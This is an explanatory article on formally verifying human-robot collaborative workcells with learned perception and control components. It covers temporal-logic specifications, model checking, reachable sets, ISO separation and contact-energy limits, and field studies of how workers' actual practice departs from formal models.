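# Formal verification of human-robot collaboration and of systems with machine-learned components

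## What does it mean to verify a robot that works with people?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system meets a stated requirement in every case the model allows. Engineers first applied it to programs, circuits and communication protocols, which are already close to mathematical objects. Human-robot collaboration, in which a person and a robot share a space and often a task, is much harder to describe mathematically. Factories long avoided this difficulty by putting robots behind fences, which is impossible when a robot's job is to hand things to people. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) points out that with a fence in place, an engineer had only to show that the fence worked, which is usually far easier than showing that the robot is safe.

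In one example workcell, a robot arm fetches parts from a rack and carries them to a bench, where a worker fastens them into a housing. A camera films the bench, and a neural network estimates from each image where the worker's head, arms and hands are. A second network predicts where they will be a moment later. A third network, called a learned policy, turns the current situation into a motion command for the arm. An ordinary program can override the policy and brake the arm.

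### What the cell must and must not do

A proof about this cell needs a model and a specification. The model lists the states the cell can be in and the ways one state can follow another. Each state includes the arm's position and speed, the worker's position, and the camera's last reading. The model leaves out nearly everything else, such as the colour of the worker's gloves, which is harmless unless the gloves cause a camera error.

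The specification is a precise statement of what the cell must or must not do. Engineers usually write it in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Two operators go a long way: G, "at every moment from now on", and F, "now or at some later moment". Here is one requirement for the cell, in words and then in symbols:

- The arm never touches the worker while it is moving: G ¬(contact ∧ moving).

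This is a safety property: something bad never happens. It permits a worker to lean on a stopped arm. (Industrial rules use finer predicates, with distances and contact energies in place of "contact".) A second requirement has a different shape:

- Whenever the worker asks for a part, the arm eventually delivers one: G (request → F delivered).

This is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually happens. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished liveness from safety for programs that run side by side, and noted in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) that the two need quite different proofs. The cell needs both, because switching the arm off would satisfy the safety property. Lamport makes the same point in *Liveness* about programs that must not use a resource at the same time, since an algorithm that never lets any of them use it satisfies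 that requirement.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined safety and liveness properties in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it. For example, "the moving arm never hits the worker" is a safety property because nothing that happens after a collision can undo it. A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. "The part eventually arrives" is a liveness property because a part that is an hour late may still arrive. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

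Software that watches the arm can catch a broken safety property, but it can never catch a broken liveness property, because a part that hasn't arrived may still be on its way. An engineer who wants an alarm for late parts has to add a deadline. "Each part arrives within ten seconds of the request" is a safety property, because the software can detect a violation once ten seconds have passed without a delivery.

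Some requirements, such as "an operator can always restart the cell", fit neither formula because they concern what could happen, while G and F alone describe one run at a time. In *Turing Lecture*, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis write this kind of requirement as AG EF start, which means that at every moment in every future, some future from that moment leads to a restart. The operators A ("for all futures") and E ("for some future") belong to branching-time logic, and no formula of the simpler linear-time logic expresses this requirement.

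### Four ways of gaining confidence

Kress-Gazit and colleagues, in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, sort the available techniques into four approaches and list them from most to least exhaustive.

Synthesis generates a controller from the specification that is correct by construction. For the workcell, an engineer would give a synthesis tool the two formulas above and a coarse map of the floor. The tool might well report that no such controller exists. If the worker can stand in the arm's path forever, no controller can both avoid contact and deliver the part. The engineer then has to weaken the liveness property, for instance to (G F clear) → G (request → F delivered), which means that if the worker leaves the path clear infinitely often, the robot eventually delivers the part after every request.

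Formal verification at design time takes an existing controller design and either proves that it meets the specification in every behaviour of the model or produces a behaviour that violates the specification.

Runtime monitoring checks the specification while the robot works and stops or slows the robot when something goes wrong. It takes little computation because the monitor considers only the behaviour that is actually happening. In *LeanSafeHRC*, Rashid (2026) wrote a monitor for collaborative assembly in Lean 4, a language in which the same definitions can be run as a program and used in proofs. The monitor compares distance, speed and contact force with thresholds, assigns one of four risk levels, and picks the mildest action that level permits, from carrying on to an emergency stop. Rashid proved that, for every choice of thresholds and every state, the monitor lets the arm carry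 on unrestricted only when the risk level is "safe". The proof does not ensure that the thresholds are sensible. It holds even for a stopping distance of one millimetre, so whoever installs the monitor has to choose suitable values. The proof does not cover the sensor readings either. Rashid ran the monitor on seven scenarios in software and has not yet connected it to a robot.

Testing runs the system, or a detailed simulation of it, on selected cases. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), for example, a search algorithm selects the cases by steering a simulated person through sequences of actions, looking for one that ends in contact with a robot moving fast enough to exceed the permitted collision force. Finding such a sequence shows that the simulated workplace has a hazard, but failing to find one does little to show that the workplace is safe. Luckcuck,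 Farrell and colleagues therefore hold in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019) that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that an autonomous robot is correct.

Exhaustive verification is not always practical because the number of cases multiplies. Emerson and colleagues note that *n* components with *m* states each can have *mⁿ* states together. Encodings that exploit regularities in circuits and protocols have made it possible to check some systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states, but a single one-megapixel greyscale image can take 256 to the power of a million values. An exhaustive proof about the workcell therefore has to replace the image with something small, such as "the worker is near", and it then applies only to a cell whose camera never mistakes a coat for a person. Simulated tests can include such mistakes, but they cover only the cases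 that someone thought to include. Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that no single technique suffices. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper on robot-assisted dressing, describes a manufacturing handover task, similar to the workcell, for which researchers combined model checking, simulation and physical experiments to check safety and liveness requirements.

### Model checking, theorem proving and reachable sets

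Most of the proofs in this field use one of three techniques.

Model checking is an automated search through every behaviour of a model for one that breaks the specification. A simple model of a workcell divides the floor into three zones, "away", "near" and "within reach", and advances time in ticks. In one tick the worker can stay put or cross into a neighbouring zone. The controller lets the arm move during the next tick only if the worker is away now. With three zones and an arm that is either moving or stopped, the model has six states. Starting with the worker away and the arm stopped, the search reaches every state except the one in which the worker is within reach and the arm is moving, so the safety property holds.

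If the camera lags by one tick, the model must also store the old reading, which raises the count to 18 states. The search then finds a two-tick violation. In the first tick, the worker steps from away to near while the arm starts moving. In the second, the worker steps within reach, and the arm keeps moving because the stored reading is still "away". Engineers value such counterexamples at least as much as proofs. Clarke, in the lecture with Emerson and Sifakis, remarks that some people use model checking only to find counterexamples.

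Theorem proving derives a property from definitions and axioms in steps that a computer checks. A common pattern, which Lamport's 1977 paper extended to programs running side by side, is to find an invariant: a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step keeps true. Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Verification of Robot Software Models with Assume-Guarantee Reasoning in Isabelle/HOL*, give a small example, a robot that advances one unit at a time towards a destination *dest* and stops for obstacles. Its variable *obs* is 1 if there is an obstacle and −1 if there is none, and *pos* holds its position. They want to show that the robot never gets stuck in a state with no permitted next step. Their invariant is

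obs ∈ {−1, 1} and pos ≤ dest.

When the robot checks for obstacles, it has one rule for *obs* = 1 and another for *obs* = −1, so one of them always applies. When it is about to move, either *pos* equals *dest* and it announces its arrival, or *pos* is smaller and it adds one. Because these are whole numbers, *pos* is still at most *dest* afterwards, so the invariant still holds. The argument is the same whether the destination is ten steps away or ten billion, while a search that visits states one at a time would have to go through every step. However, a person has to supply the invariant, and the part about *obs* also depends on other software, because the robot shares that variable with the rest of the system. If a faulty detector sets *obs* to 0, neither rule applies and the robot gets stuck.

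Reachable sets suit continuous motion, where there are no ticks or zones to enumerate. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system could be in by then. Nobody can compute it exactly in general, so Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, compute a larger set that encloses it. They bound the speed of each part of the human body, for example at 1.6 metres per second, and allow for error and delay in the measurement. Suppose the camera in the workcell locates a hand to within 2 centimetres, the estimate is 50 milliseconds old, and the arm needs 250 milliseconds to stop. By the time the arm is at rest, the hand lies somewhere in a ball around its reported position with radius

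0.02 + 1.6 × (0.05 + 0.25) = 0.50 metres.

The moving arm cannot hit the worker if the space it sweeps while braking does not overlap this ball or the corresponding volumes for the rest of the body. If they do overlap, a collision might still be impossible, because the enclosing set is too large. In that case the arm brakes unnecessarily, which wastes time but does not injure anyone.

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) cite a speed bound of 2.0 metres per second from the safety standard ISO 13855. Using it in the same sum gives a radius of 0.62 metres and nearly doubles the volume the arm has to avoid.

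### Where the learned components sit

The workcell contains learned components in three places: perception, prediction and control. Each raises its own question.

For perception, the requirement might be that the estimated position of a person's hand is within 2 centimetres of its true position. This is easy to state in words but hard to formalise, because it relates an image to the world and no formula defines which grids of pixels show a hand. An engineer can prove some properties of the network's arithmetic, for instance that slightly brightening one particular image barely shifts the estimate. Such a proof doesn't show that the original estimate was right, and engineers need data to find out how often the network errs and on what sort of images.

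Correct prediction is harder to define, because even a perfect record of the worker's past movements doesn't determine what the worker will do next. The worker may drop a screw and lunge for it. Verification therefore requires deciding how small a chance of a wrong prediction is acceptable in return for a smaller region the robot must avoid. In a 2026 study by Thumm and colleagues, learned predictions with statistical margins took up 7.6 times less volume than predictions based on the standard's worst-case speed. The margins are valid only if new movements resemble those used for calibration and exactly one person is present.

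The control policy is the easiest of the three to contain. Its output is a proposed motion, and a conventional program can compute where that motion would take the arm before the arm moves. Whether a verified layer can block unsafe proposals in time therefore matters more than whether the policy is good, which is the idea behind safety shields. This helps with a problem that Eder and colleagues raised in 2014. The guidance then in preparation for collaborative robots required hardware, software and task to be in finished form before anyone assessed the risks, but a robot that learns new tasks from its operator never reaches a finished form.

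Failures in these components can undermine the safeguards. The reachable-set check rejects an unsafe motion proposed by the policy, but it relies on the camera network to locate the worker. If the network places the worker's hand half a metre from its true position, the check starts from the wrong point and can approve an unsafe motion.

### What the guarantee depends on

Every guarantee for such a cell has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this property holds". The form is as old as the temporal logic of programs: Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" Is Sometimes "Not Never"*, already wrote the standard safety property as an implication, INIT → G GOOD, where INIT states that the system started properly. With a person in the loop, the left-hand side grows. For the workcell it would have to include at least the following:

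- The arm starts at rest, follows its commands to within a known error, and brakes within 250 milliseconds.
- The camera system reports every part of the worker's body, at most 2 centimetres off and at most 50 milliseconds late.
- No part of the worker's body moves faster than 1.6 metres per second.
- Nobody else enters the cell.
- Where the 2-centimetre figure comes from test data, the images in daily use resemble the test images.
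- The checking program runs on time and does what its model does.
- For the liveness property, the worker keeps clearing the arm's path, the rack holds parts, and the policy does not propose unacceptable motions forever.

An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false, so a visitor who violates a safety theorem's assumptions by wandering into the cell doesn't refute the theorem, but isn't covered by it either. Strong assumptions also make proofs easier. If we assume that the worker never comes within reach, every controller is safe, even one that swings the arm at random. A comparison of two verified systems should therefore start with their assumptions.

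Kress-Gazit and colleagues see an advantage in having to write the assumptions down, because a designer who knows them can plan for them to fail. Some are easy to monitor during operation. For example, each camera frame can carry a timestamp, and the arm can slow down when a frame is late. Assumptions about the worker are harder to deal with. Hendry (2025), in *Human-Robot Interaction in the Design and Verification of Robotic Systems*, observes that the people who know most about human behaviour, such as psychologists and human-factors engineers, cannot reasonably be expected to have the expertise that existing verification tools require.

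## Which safety limits can be written as formulas?

The requirement that a moving arm never touches the worker, G ¬(contact ∧ moving), contains no numbers. To check it in a real cell, an engineer needs to know how far away the worker must be for the arm to stop in time. If some contact is acceptable, the engineer also needs to know how hard the arm may hit. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) give formulas for both.

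*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists the four kinds of collaborative operation in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people. In the first, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space. In the second, it moves only as the person guides it by hand. The other two let the robot work by itself near a person. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away to stop before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force, pressure or energy of that contact below pain and injury limits.

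### Keeping enough distance

ISO defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person in the workspace. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, write it for a robot that brakes uniformly:

R ≥ v·t + h·(t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

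- v·t is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake. Here v is the speed of its fastest point, and t is the reaction time of the scanner, the control computer and the brakes together.
- h·(t + v/a) is how far the person walks in the meantime. The walking speed h is 1.6 metres per second, a figure from ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards given how fast people approach. The robot decelerates at rate a, so v/a is its braking time.
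- v²/(2a) is how far the robot travels while braking.
- C is an allowance for sensor error and for reach, since a person's outstretched arm may enter the field before the scanner detects anyone.

Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.4 seconds, so a is 2.5 metres per second squared. It covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres while braking. The person walks 0.8 metres in the full half second the robot takes to stop. These distances add up to 1.1 metres, and the engineer then adds C.

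Most of that distance comes from the person, who keeps walking until the robot stops. A faster robot needs more room because it travels further while braking and takes longer to stop, so the person also walks further. With the same brakes, the distance grows to 2.44 metres if the robot moves at 2 metres per second and shrinks to 0.58 metres if it moves at half a metre per second. If the person approaches at 2.0 metres per second, the higher bound mentioned earlier, the original 1.1 metres becomes 1.3.

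The formula describes a robot and a person moving straight toward each other. A robot moving sideways or away needs less room. The reachable-set calculation in the previous section accounts for this by replacing the robot's terms in the formula with the space the arm would sweep while braking. According to Thumm and colleagues, methods of this kind let a robot keep working with a person about 0.2 metres away, as long as sensors track the person's pose continuously.

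Many factories use a cruder method, in which a laser scanner monitors a fixed field on the floor. A large field permits a high speed, but passers-by often step into it and stop the robot. Shrinking the field avoids those stops, but the robot must then move more slowly or brake harder, and a heavy arm may be unable to brake harder. With the brakes and reaction time of the worked example, and C set to zero, shrinking the field from 1.744 to 1.435 metres would lower the permitted speed from about 1.5 to 1.3 metres per second.

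Those two field sizes come from one of two production cells that Bajrami and colleagues filmed over several shifts. They replayed the recorded movements against a set of permissible fields and recommended the one that would lose the least time. The smaller field was better for this cell, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. Two cells are a small sample, but the experiment shows how much the choice of field depends on foot traffic, which nobody knows when the cell is set up. The camera played no part in stopping the robot, so if it miscounted people, the recommendation would be worse but the scanner would still protect the worker.

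### What happens in a contact

Power and force limiting relaxes the requirement. Instead of forbidding contact with a moving arm, it permits gentle contact:

G (contact → energy ≤ limit)

The limit depends on the body part, the shape of the surface that touches it, and whether the body part can move away. In a constrained contact, the robot clamps a body part against a fixed object, such as a bench, or between two of its own links. In an unconstrained contact, the body part can recoil.

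A contact also has two phases. In the transient phase, which Thumm and colleagues take to be the first half second, the force rises to a sharp peak. In the quasi-static phase that follows, a clamped body part stays under steady pressure. A free body part has moved away by then, so the second phase hardly matters for it. ISO's 2016 specification used "transient contact" for a contact in which the person is not clamped and can recoil, but here "transient" always refers to the phase.

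Elementary mechanics explains much of the difference between clamped and free. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms strikes a resting hand. If the hand is flat against a bench, the tissue has to absorb all the arm's kinetic energy. A free hand, with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, gets pushed along instead. The two bodies reach a common speed, and the tissue absorbs only

½ · (4.26 × 0.6)/(4.26 + 0.6) · v²,

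which is about an eighth of the energy in the clamped case. The real hand is attached to an arm, so this sum exaggerates how easily it gets out of the way.

Energy can be converted into force if the tissue behaves like a spring. A spring of stiffness K pushes back with force Kx when compressed by x, and the energy it absorbs is T = ½Kx². The peak force is √(2KT), the formula used in the final draft of ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot cells. With a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre, for example, 0.49 joules produce a peak force of about 221 newtons. Since energy grows with the square of speed, the peak force is proportional to speed.

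The arm has to be slow enough before it touches anyone. Researchers have also tried letting it move fast and stopping it when changes in motor current reveal contact. Thumm and colleagues report that such reactions come too late to reduce the first peak in force much, although they do help to relieve a steady clamping force.

Like most work on power and force limiting, the analysis by Thumm and colleagues assumes that the person does not actively move into a harmful contact, so the closing speed never exceeds the robot's own speed. If an arm moving at 0.48 metres per second meets a hand coming the other way at 1.6 metres per second, the closing speed is 2.08 metres per second, and the collision energy is nearly nineteen times what it would be if the hand were still.

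### How heavy is a moving arm?

To turn an energy limit into a speed limit, an engineer needs the robot's effective mass, also called its reflected mass. This is the mass of a simple lump that would carry the same energy as the robot when moving at the speed of the point of contact. The weight on the robot's data sheet is the wrong value because it includes the base, which isn't moving, so a person who bumps into the gripper doesn't have to stop it.

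A uniform 12-kilogram rod that swings about one end illustrates the idea. At the tip, its reflected mass is a third of its weight, or 4 kilograms. At the midpoint, which moves half as fast for the same energy, the reflected mass is 16 kilograms, more than the whole rod weighs. A robot arm has several joints, so its reflected mass also depends on its posture and on the direction of the blow. In matrix form, with B(q) for the arm's inertia in posture q and J for the Jacobian matrix that converts joint speeds into the velocity of the contact point, the reflected mass in the direction of a unit vector n is

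m = 1 / (nᵀ J B(q)⁻¹ Jᵀ n).

The final draft of ISO 10218-2 uses a simpler estimate, half of the robot's total mass. For the rod, that gives 6 kilograms everywhere, which is cautious at the tip but understates the energy at the midpoint by a factor of 2.7. Experiments by Kirschner and colleagues, cited by Thumm and colleagues, led to the same criticism for real robots, that the half-mass estimate is incorrect and engineers should use the reflected mass.

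To calculate the reflected mass, an engineer must know the direction of the contact, and nobody knows in advance which way a worker's hand will be facing. One proposal averages over all possible directions, but an average cannot support a guarantee because the actual collision may be worse than average. Thumm and colleagues instead bound the kinetic energy of all the moving parts that can contribute to the contact, whatever its direction.

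### From energy limits to speeds

The table shows some of the energy limits that Thumm and colleagues compiled for five body parts and four shapes of contact surface. The speeds follow from v = √(2T/m), where T is the energy limit and m is the reflected mass. We use 4.26 kilograms for m, which they calculated for one arm at one point of contact. The same arm in a different posture would have different speed limits.

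| Body part and surface | Type of contact | Energy limit (joules) | Speed at 4.26 kg (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, blunt | either | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Hand, edge | constrained | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Hand, edge | unconstrained | 0.375 | 0.42 |
| Hand, wedge | constrained | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Hand, wedge | unconstrained | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Chest, blunt | either | 1.6 | 0.87 |
| Chest, edge | unconstrained | 0.2 | 0.31 |
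| Face, blunt | either | 0.11 | 0.23 |

An edge that might clamp a hand may move at only about a quarter of the speed allowed when the same edge can only strike a free hand. A robot that cannot tell the two situations apart must always use the lower speed, so proving that clamping is impossible lets it move faster. Thumm and colleagues built a safety shield that proves this while the robot runs.

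The safe speed also depends on which body part the arm could hit. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that companies typically set one constant speed to suit the most restrictive collision possible at a workplace. If the worker could bend down and put their face in the arm's path, that speed would be 0.23 metres per second for this arm, even when only hands are near it.

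The final draft of ISO 10218-2 also has a reduced-speed mode, in which any contact counts as safe if the robot has a blunt surface and moves at less than 0.25 metres per second. Thumm and colleagues object that a heavy enough robot exceeds the contact limits even at that speed, and the table supports this. At 0.25 metres per second, a reflected mass of 4.26 kilograms carries 0.13 joules, slightly more than the limit for the face. A blunt contact with the hand exceeds its limit once the reflected mass passes 15.7 kilograms. The rule rightly excludes edges, since 0.13 joules is more than six times the limit for a clamped edge.

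### Pain and injury studies

The blunt limits in the table come from the ISO draft, and the research behind them is mostly about pain. Drives & Controls, a trade magazine, reported that ISO/TS 15066 included results from a study of pain thresholds for specific body parts. In such studies, a blunt object presses on or strikes a body part, and the volunteer reports when it begins to hurt. Thumm and colleagues think later experiments broadly support the ISO values for clamped, blunt contact, but they also note that results vary widely between studies. People differ in what they call painful, so a threshold based on their reports is uncertain.

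The limits for sharp shapes come from a different kind of evidence. Kirschner and colleagues tested for skin damage on substitutes for the human hand. Using their results means assuming that human skin resembles the skin of dewclaws, the small vestigial toes of some animals. In their first study, they found that the ISO limits are too high to prevent skin damage when an edged or pointed object clamps the hand. In the table, the limit is 0.49 joules for a blunt surface and 0.02 joules for a clamped edge, about a twenty-fifth as much.

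A second study by the same group examined unconstrained contact and found critical skin injuries only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times those in the clamped case. Thumm and colleagues adopted more cautious limits for the hand. For equal masses, their limits allow a robot to hit a free hand roughly three to six times as fast as a clamped one.

Because the table combines two kinds of evidence, it permits a wedge to strike a free hand with 2.0 joules but a blunt surface with only 0.49, even though people would rather be hit by the blunt surface. The wedge limit probably marks the onset of skin injury and the blunt limit the onset of pain, which begins at a much lower energy. Proving that a robot stays within every limit in the table therefore doesn't prove that its contacts are painless.

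Another ISO committee, responsible for machinery in general, has drafted a rival set of limits. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) sorts contacts by frequency as well as by type. It sets two limits for brief impacts. The lower one, 0.18 joules per square centimetre and 44 newtons, is below the threshold of pain and applies however often the contact occurs. The higher one, 1.0 joule per square centimetre and 120 newtons, applies to contacts that happen to the same person at most once a day and allows some risk of minor bruising. For sustained pressure, the corresponding forces are 22 and 43 newtons.

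These figures apply to every body part up to and including the shoulders, while the robot standard has separate limits for a hand and a chest. For the smallest contact area in the draft, 0.8 square centimetres, the energy limits are 0.14 and 0.8 joules. The robot standard's limit for a hand, 0.49 joules, lies between them. An arm with a reflected mass of 4.26 kilograms could move at 0.26 metres per second under the stricter limit and 0.61 under the looser one, so the choice of document can more than double the permitted speed. The draft is not final, however, and ISO referred it back to the committee in October 2025.

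### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and its February 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot itself and is mainly for manufacturers. Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpiece, the task program and the safeguards for people nearby. According to Wiley Industry News' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (2025), the term "collaborative application" replaces "collaborative robot", which reflects this division. Even an arm with soft covers and force sensors may be dangerous when its gripper holds a knife, so the arm alone cannot qualify as safe.

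The main change for manufacturers is that more safety functions are required. These are the parts of the control system that people rely on for protection, such as a speed limit or a protective stop. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, writes that the 2011 edition required only a few of them and the new one requires more than 20. Nelson Shea works for the robot maker Universal Robots and led the introduction of ISO/TS 15066 as chair of the responsible ISO working group. The new edition also states requirements that earlier readers had to infer, and it adds rules on cybersecurity. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, it also creates a separate class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, with reduced requirements for their control systems.

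Part 2 now incorporates the content of ISO/TS 15066. The table of contents of ISO/TS 15066, published by DIN, the German standards body, lists the contact limits in an annex marked "informative", which means they are guidance and not a requirement. The merger may be temporary, since Nelson Shea expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a separate standard eventually. A revision is under way, and DIN's *Collaborative Safety* records that work on a new first part, ISO 15066-1, which covers biomechanical thresholds and data, began in June 2025. A verified controller should therefore treat contact limits as parameters, so that a new table doesn't require a new proof.

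Countries adopt the standard under different names. The US version, R15.06-2025, reproduces both ISO parts in full, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. A3, the US automation industry association, announced a third part for companies that use robot cells. The Canadian version, Z434, changes the scope, according to CSA, the Canadian standards body. Nelson Shea writes that the European Union adopts the standard automatically when it is published. She expected the 2011 edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027, by which time manufacturers need to comply with the new one.

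Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German firms that install robots, in which 75% of respondents said that safety standards restrict what collaborative robots can achieve. They named ISO/TS 15066 most often. Better sensors or tighter calculations could recover some of the speed lost to these limits, but changing a cell that has already passed its acceptance test requires a new risk assessment. Only 32% of respondents thought that a reassessment based on new data would be worthwhile for a cell already in operation.

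### Harms outside the formulas

Both formulas concern the arm's motion, but an arm can hurt people in other ways. Suppose the workcell's gripper drops a one-kilogram part from one metre above the floor. The part lands with 9.8 joules, twenty times the limit for a blunt contact with the hand, and slowing or stopping the arm doesn't help. The kind of load can matter as well as its weight. ISO (2025) excludes loads such as molten metal and acids from the scope of Part 2, along with the hazards that arise when a robot travels on a mobile platform or when members of the public have access.

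Tools raise a similar problem. The full table by Thumm and colleagues covers blunt surfaces, wedges, edges and sheets but not drill bits, and the arm's kinetic energy does not include the energy of a spinning tool. The formula therefore gives zero contact energy for a motionless arm with a running drill. Neither the table nor the formula covers heat or light. A note in Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) leaves the extra hazards of welding, laser cutting and machining to the design of the application, so somebody has to identify each hazard and add a requirement for it.

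The contact limits also treat each contact as a separate event, so an arm can nudge a worker's hand 200 times in a shift, with 0.48 joules each time, without exceeding the limit for the hand. The machinery draft does distinguish daily from frequent contact, but it leaves out what may follow a contact, such as a fall or a heart attack.

Psychological strain is harder still to express as a number. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* points out that protecting an operator can include preventing psychological harm from threatening movements, and cites a review that lists psychological considerations as one of four categories of safety methods. Neither formula has a term for such harm. An arm that repeatedly lunges towards a worker but always stops in time satisfies the distance requirement, even if it frightens the worker.

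## Why do human work practices resist formal specification?

Much of what people want from a collaborative robot depends on the work being done, unlike the formulas for distance and contact energy, which stay the same whether the worker is fastening a screw or looking for a dropped one. The robot should help when help is welcome, hand over a part when the worker is ready for it, and otherwise keep out of the way. Such requirements are hard to write as formulas because they are often vague, and because people improvise, change their behaviour as they get used to the robot, and differ from one another. Each problem needs its own remedy. Measuring more workers, for example, would show how much they differ, but it wouldn't settle how much help is too much.

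### Vague requirements

Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of a rehabilitation robot that helps a patient move. It has to keep the patient upright, but it also has to stay out of the way as much as possible, because the therapy works better when the patient does the moving. The robot should assist but not over-assist. Keeping the patient upright is easy to write as G upright. A first attempt at the rest might be

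G (assist → ¬able),

where "able" means that the patient could have finished the movement alone. No sensor measures that. It depends on what would have happened if the robot had held back, and the robot can find out only by holding back, which risks a fall. An engineer could substitute something measurable, such as "the patient has made no progress for two seconds". A patient who pauses to rest would then get unwanted help, and one who is losing their balance would wait too long for it. A proof could show that the controller obeys the two-second rule, but only a therapist can judge whether the rule is a good one.

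Even "no dangerous contact" is open to interpretation, and each interpretation would produce a different formula. In 2019, researchers interviewed managers, technicians and operators at 15 Danish companies about installing collaborative robots, or "cobots", and watched the cobots at work. Some companies read the standards strictly and measured the force of every contact they could imagine. Another accepted knocks from the cobot, reasoning that anyone in a factory may bump into a hard object. One company assessed every point where a person might get caught, while another set aside situations that people would have to get into deliberately. Almost all of the 28 cobots came from the same manufacturer, so the differences lay mostly in how each company understood the requirement.

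### Improvisation

A common way to model a worker is to copy the written procedure. *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), based on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's study of people struggling with a photocopier's automated help system, explains why this fails. Suchman argued that plans do not determine actions. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but once in the water, they respond to the currents with skills that the plan doesn't describe. The plan still helps them start from a good position.

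Two of the Danish companies discovered such a skill by trying to automate it. Each wanted a cobot to pick up a steel part, hold it in a hydraulic press until the press had bent it, and put it down. One company succeeded because its part did not need very precise positioning. The other gave up after six months. Its operator had been jiggling the part almost imperceptibly at the crucial moment, which made the bend more accurate. The operator was unaware of doing this, so an engineer who asked for a full description of the job would not have learned about it.

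However, the Danish evidence is about cobots that take over a task, so we can learn little from it about tasks that people and cobots share. At all 15 companies, people loaded, emptied and supervised the cobots but did not interact with them while they ran.

*Systems-theoretic interdependence analysis in robot-assisted warehouse management* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2023) studies a warehouse where people and robots depend closely on each other. Mobile robots carry orders between the shelves, and human pickers load the robots. The researchers read the manuals, interviewed six operators and five supervisors or managers, and spent eight hours observing. They used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which maps the activities in a workplace and how each one depends on the others. It is meant to show how small, ordinary deviations can combine into a serious one. The method distinguishes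 work as done from work as imagined, for instance by managers or designers.

Their main safety example is an accident in which a robot drove down a flight of stairs while nobody was nearby. Staff had rearranged the racks without updating the position codes on them. When someone later reset a robot by pointing it at one of these codes, the robot got its location wrong and headed for a doorway to the stairs. The door was usually closed, but staff had opened it to improve ventilation during the Covid-19 pandemic. The robot's laser scanner looked for obstacles at its own height and could not detect a hole in the floor.

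Suppose an engineer had proved beforehand that the robot stops for every obstacle its scanner detects:

G (obstacle detected → F stopped).

The accident would not have violated this formula. The proof would have been correct but would not have prevented the accident, because safety also depended on closed doors and up-to-date codes. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest codes that people can read too, so that whoever resets a robot can notice a mismatch. Finding such combinations in advance is much harder than seeing the remedy afterwards, and they acknowledge that analysing every activity in a warehouse would take several analysts a great deal of time.

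The accident followed a change to the building and a manual reset, neither of which is part of routine picking. Many industrial robot accidents also happen outside normal operation, during programming, maintenance, testing, setup or adjustment, according to the technical manual of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. A specification for normal production does not cover these activities. In the example workcell, a technician who reaches in to adjust the gripper may violate several of the proof's assumptions at once.

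Engineers can at least measure how far the work departs from the plan. Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues, in *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, describe how they did this in RECOLL, a project that put a large assistive robot into a station where workers assemble and take apart pallets for machining. They divided the station into regions and listed where the worker and the robot should be during each subtask. In symbols, the intended behaviour for subtask *k* is

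G (subtask = k → worker ∈ Rₖ),

where Rₖ is the set of permitted regions. A tracking system then compared the intended regions with the actual ones. It also recorded when a tracked point on the worker came within 0.5 metres of one on the robot, the distance at which the robot stops unless the task requires closer contact. They treat frequent mismatches as a sign that the model of the task is wrong, and not only as mistakes by the worker. The guidance doesn't report how many mismatches or near misses occurred, so it shows how to measure the gap but not how large it was.

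### Adaptation to the robot

A model that describes workers accurately in their first week may be wrong by their tenth. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that people become less cautious with machines as they get to know them, for instance by cutting corners or passing closer to obstacles. People also tire during the day, and a patient's abilities may improve or decline over months.

A person's behaviour can change within a single session. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, asked 68 people with no experience of the robot to fill a shelf with its help. The robot was programmed to fail at certain steps, and eight times per session it asked the person to take an object back. It released the object when it measured a pull of at least 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object. Otherwise, it let go ten seconds after its request.

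Some participants pulled the object out within three seconds of touching it, while others pulled hesitantly and took longer. A third group held the object without pulling hard enough, and some of them told the robot to let go. Over the session, 48 of the 68 participants changed how they took objects, and 27 of them made a large change, switching between pulling and merely holding.

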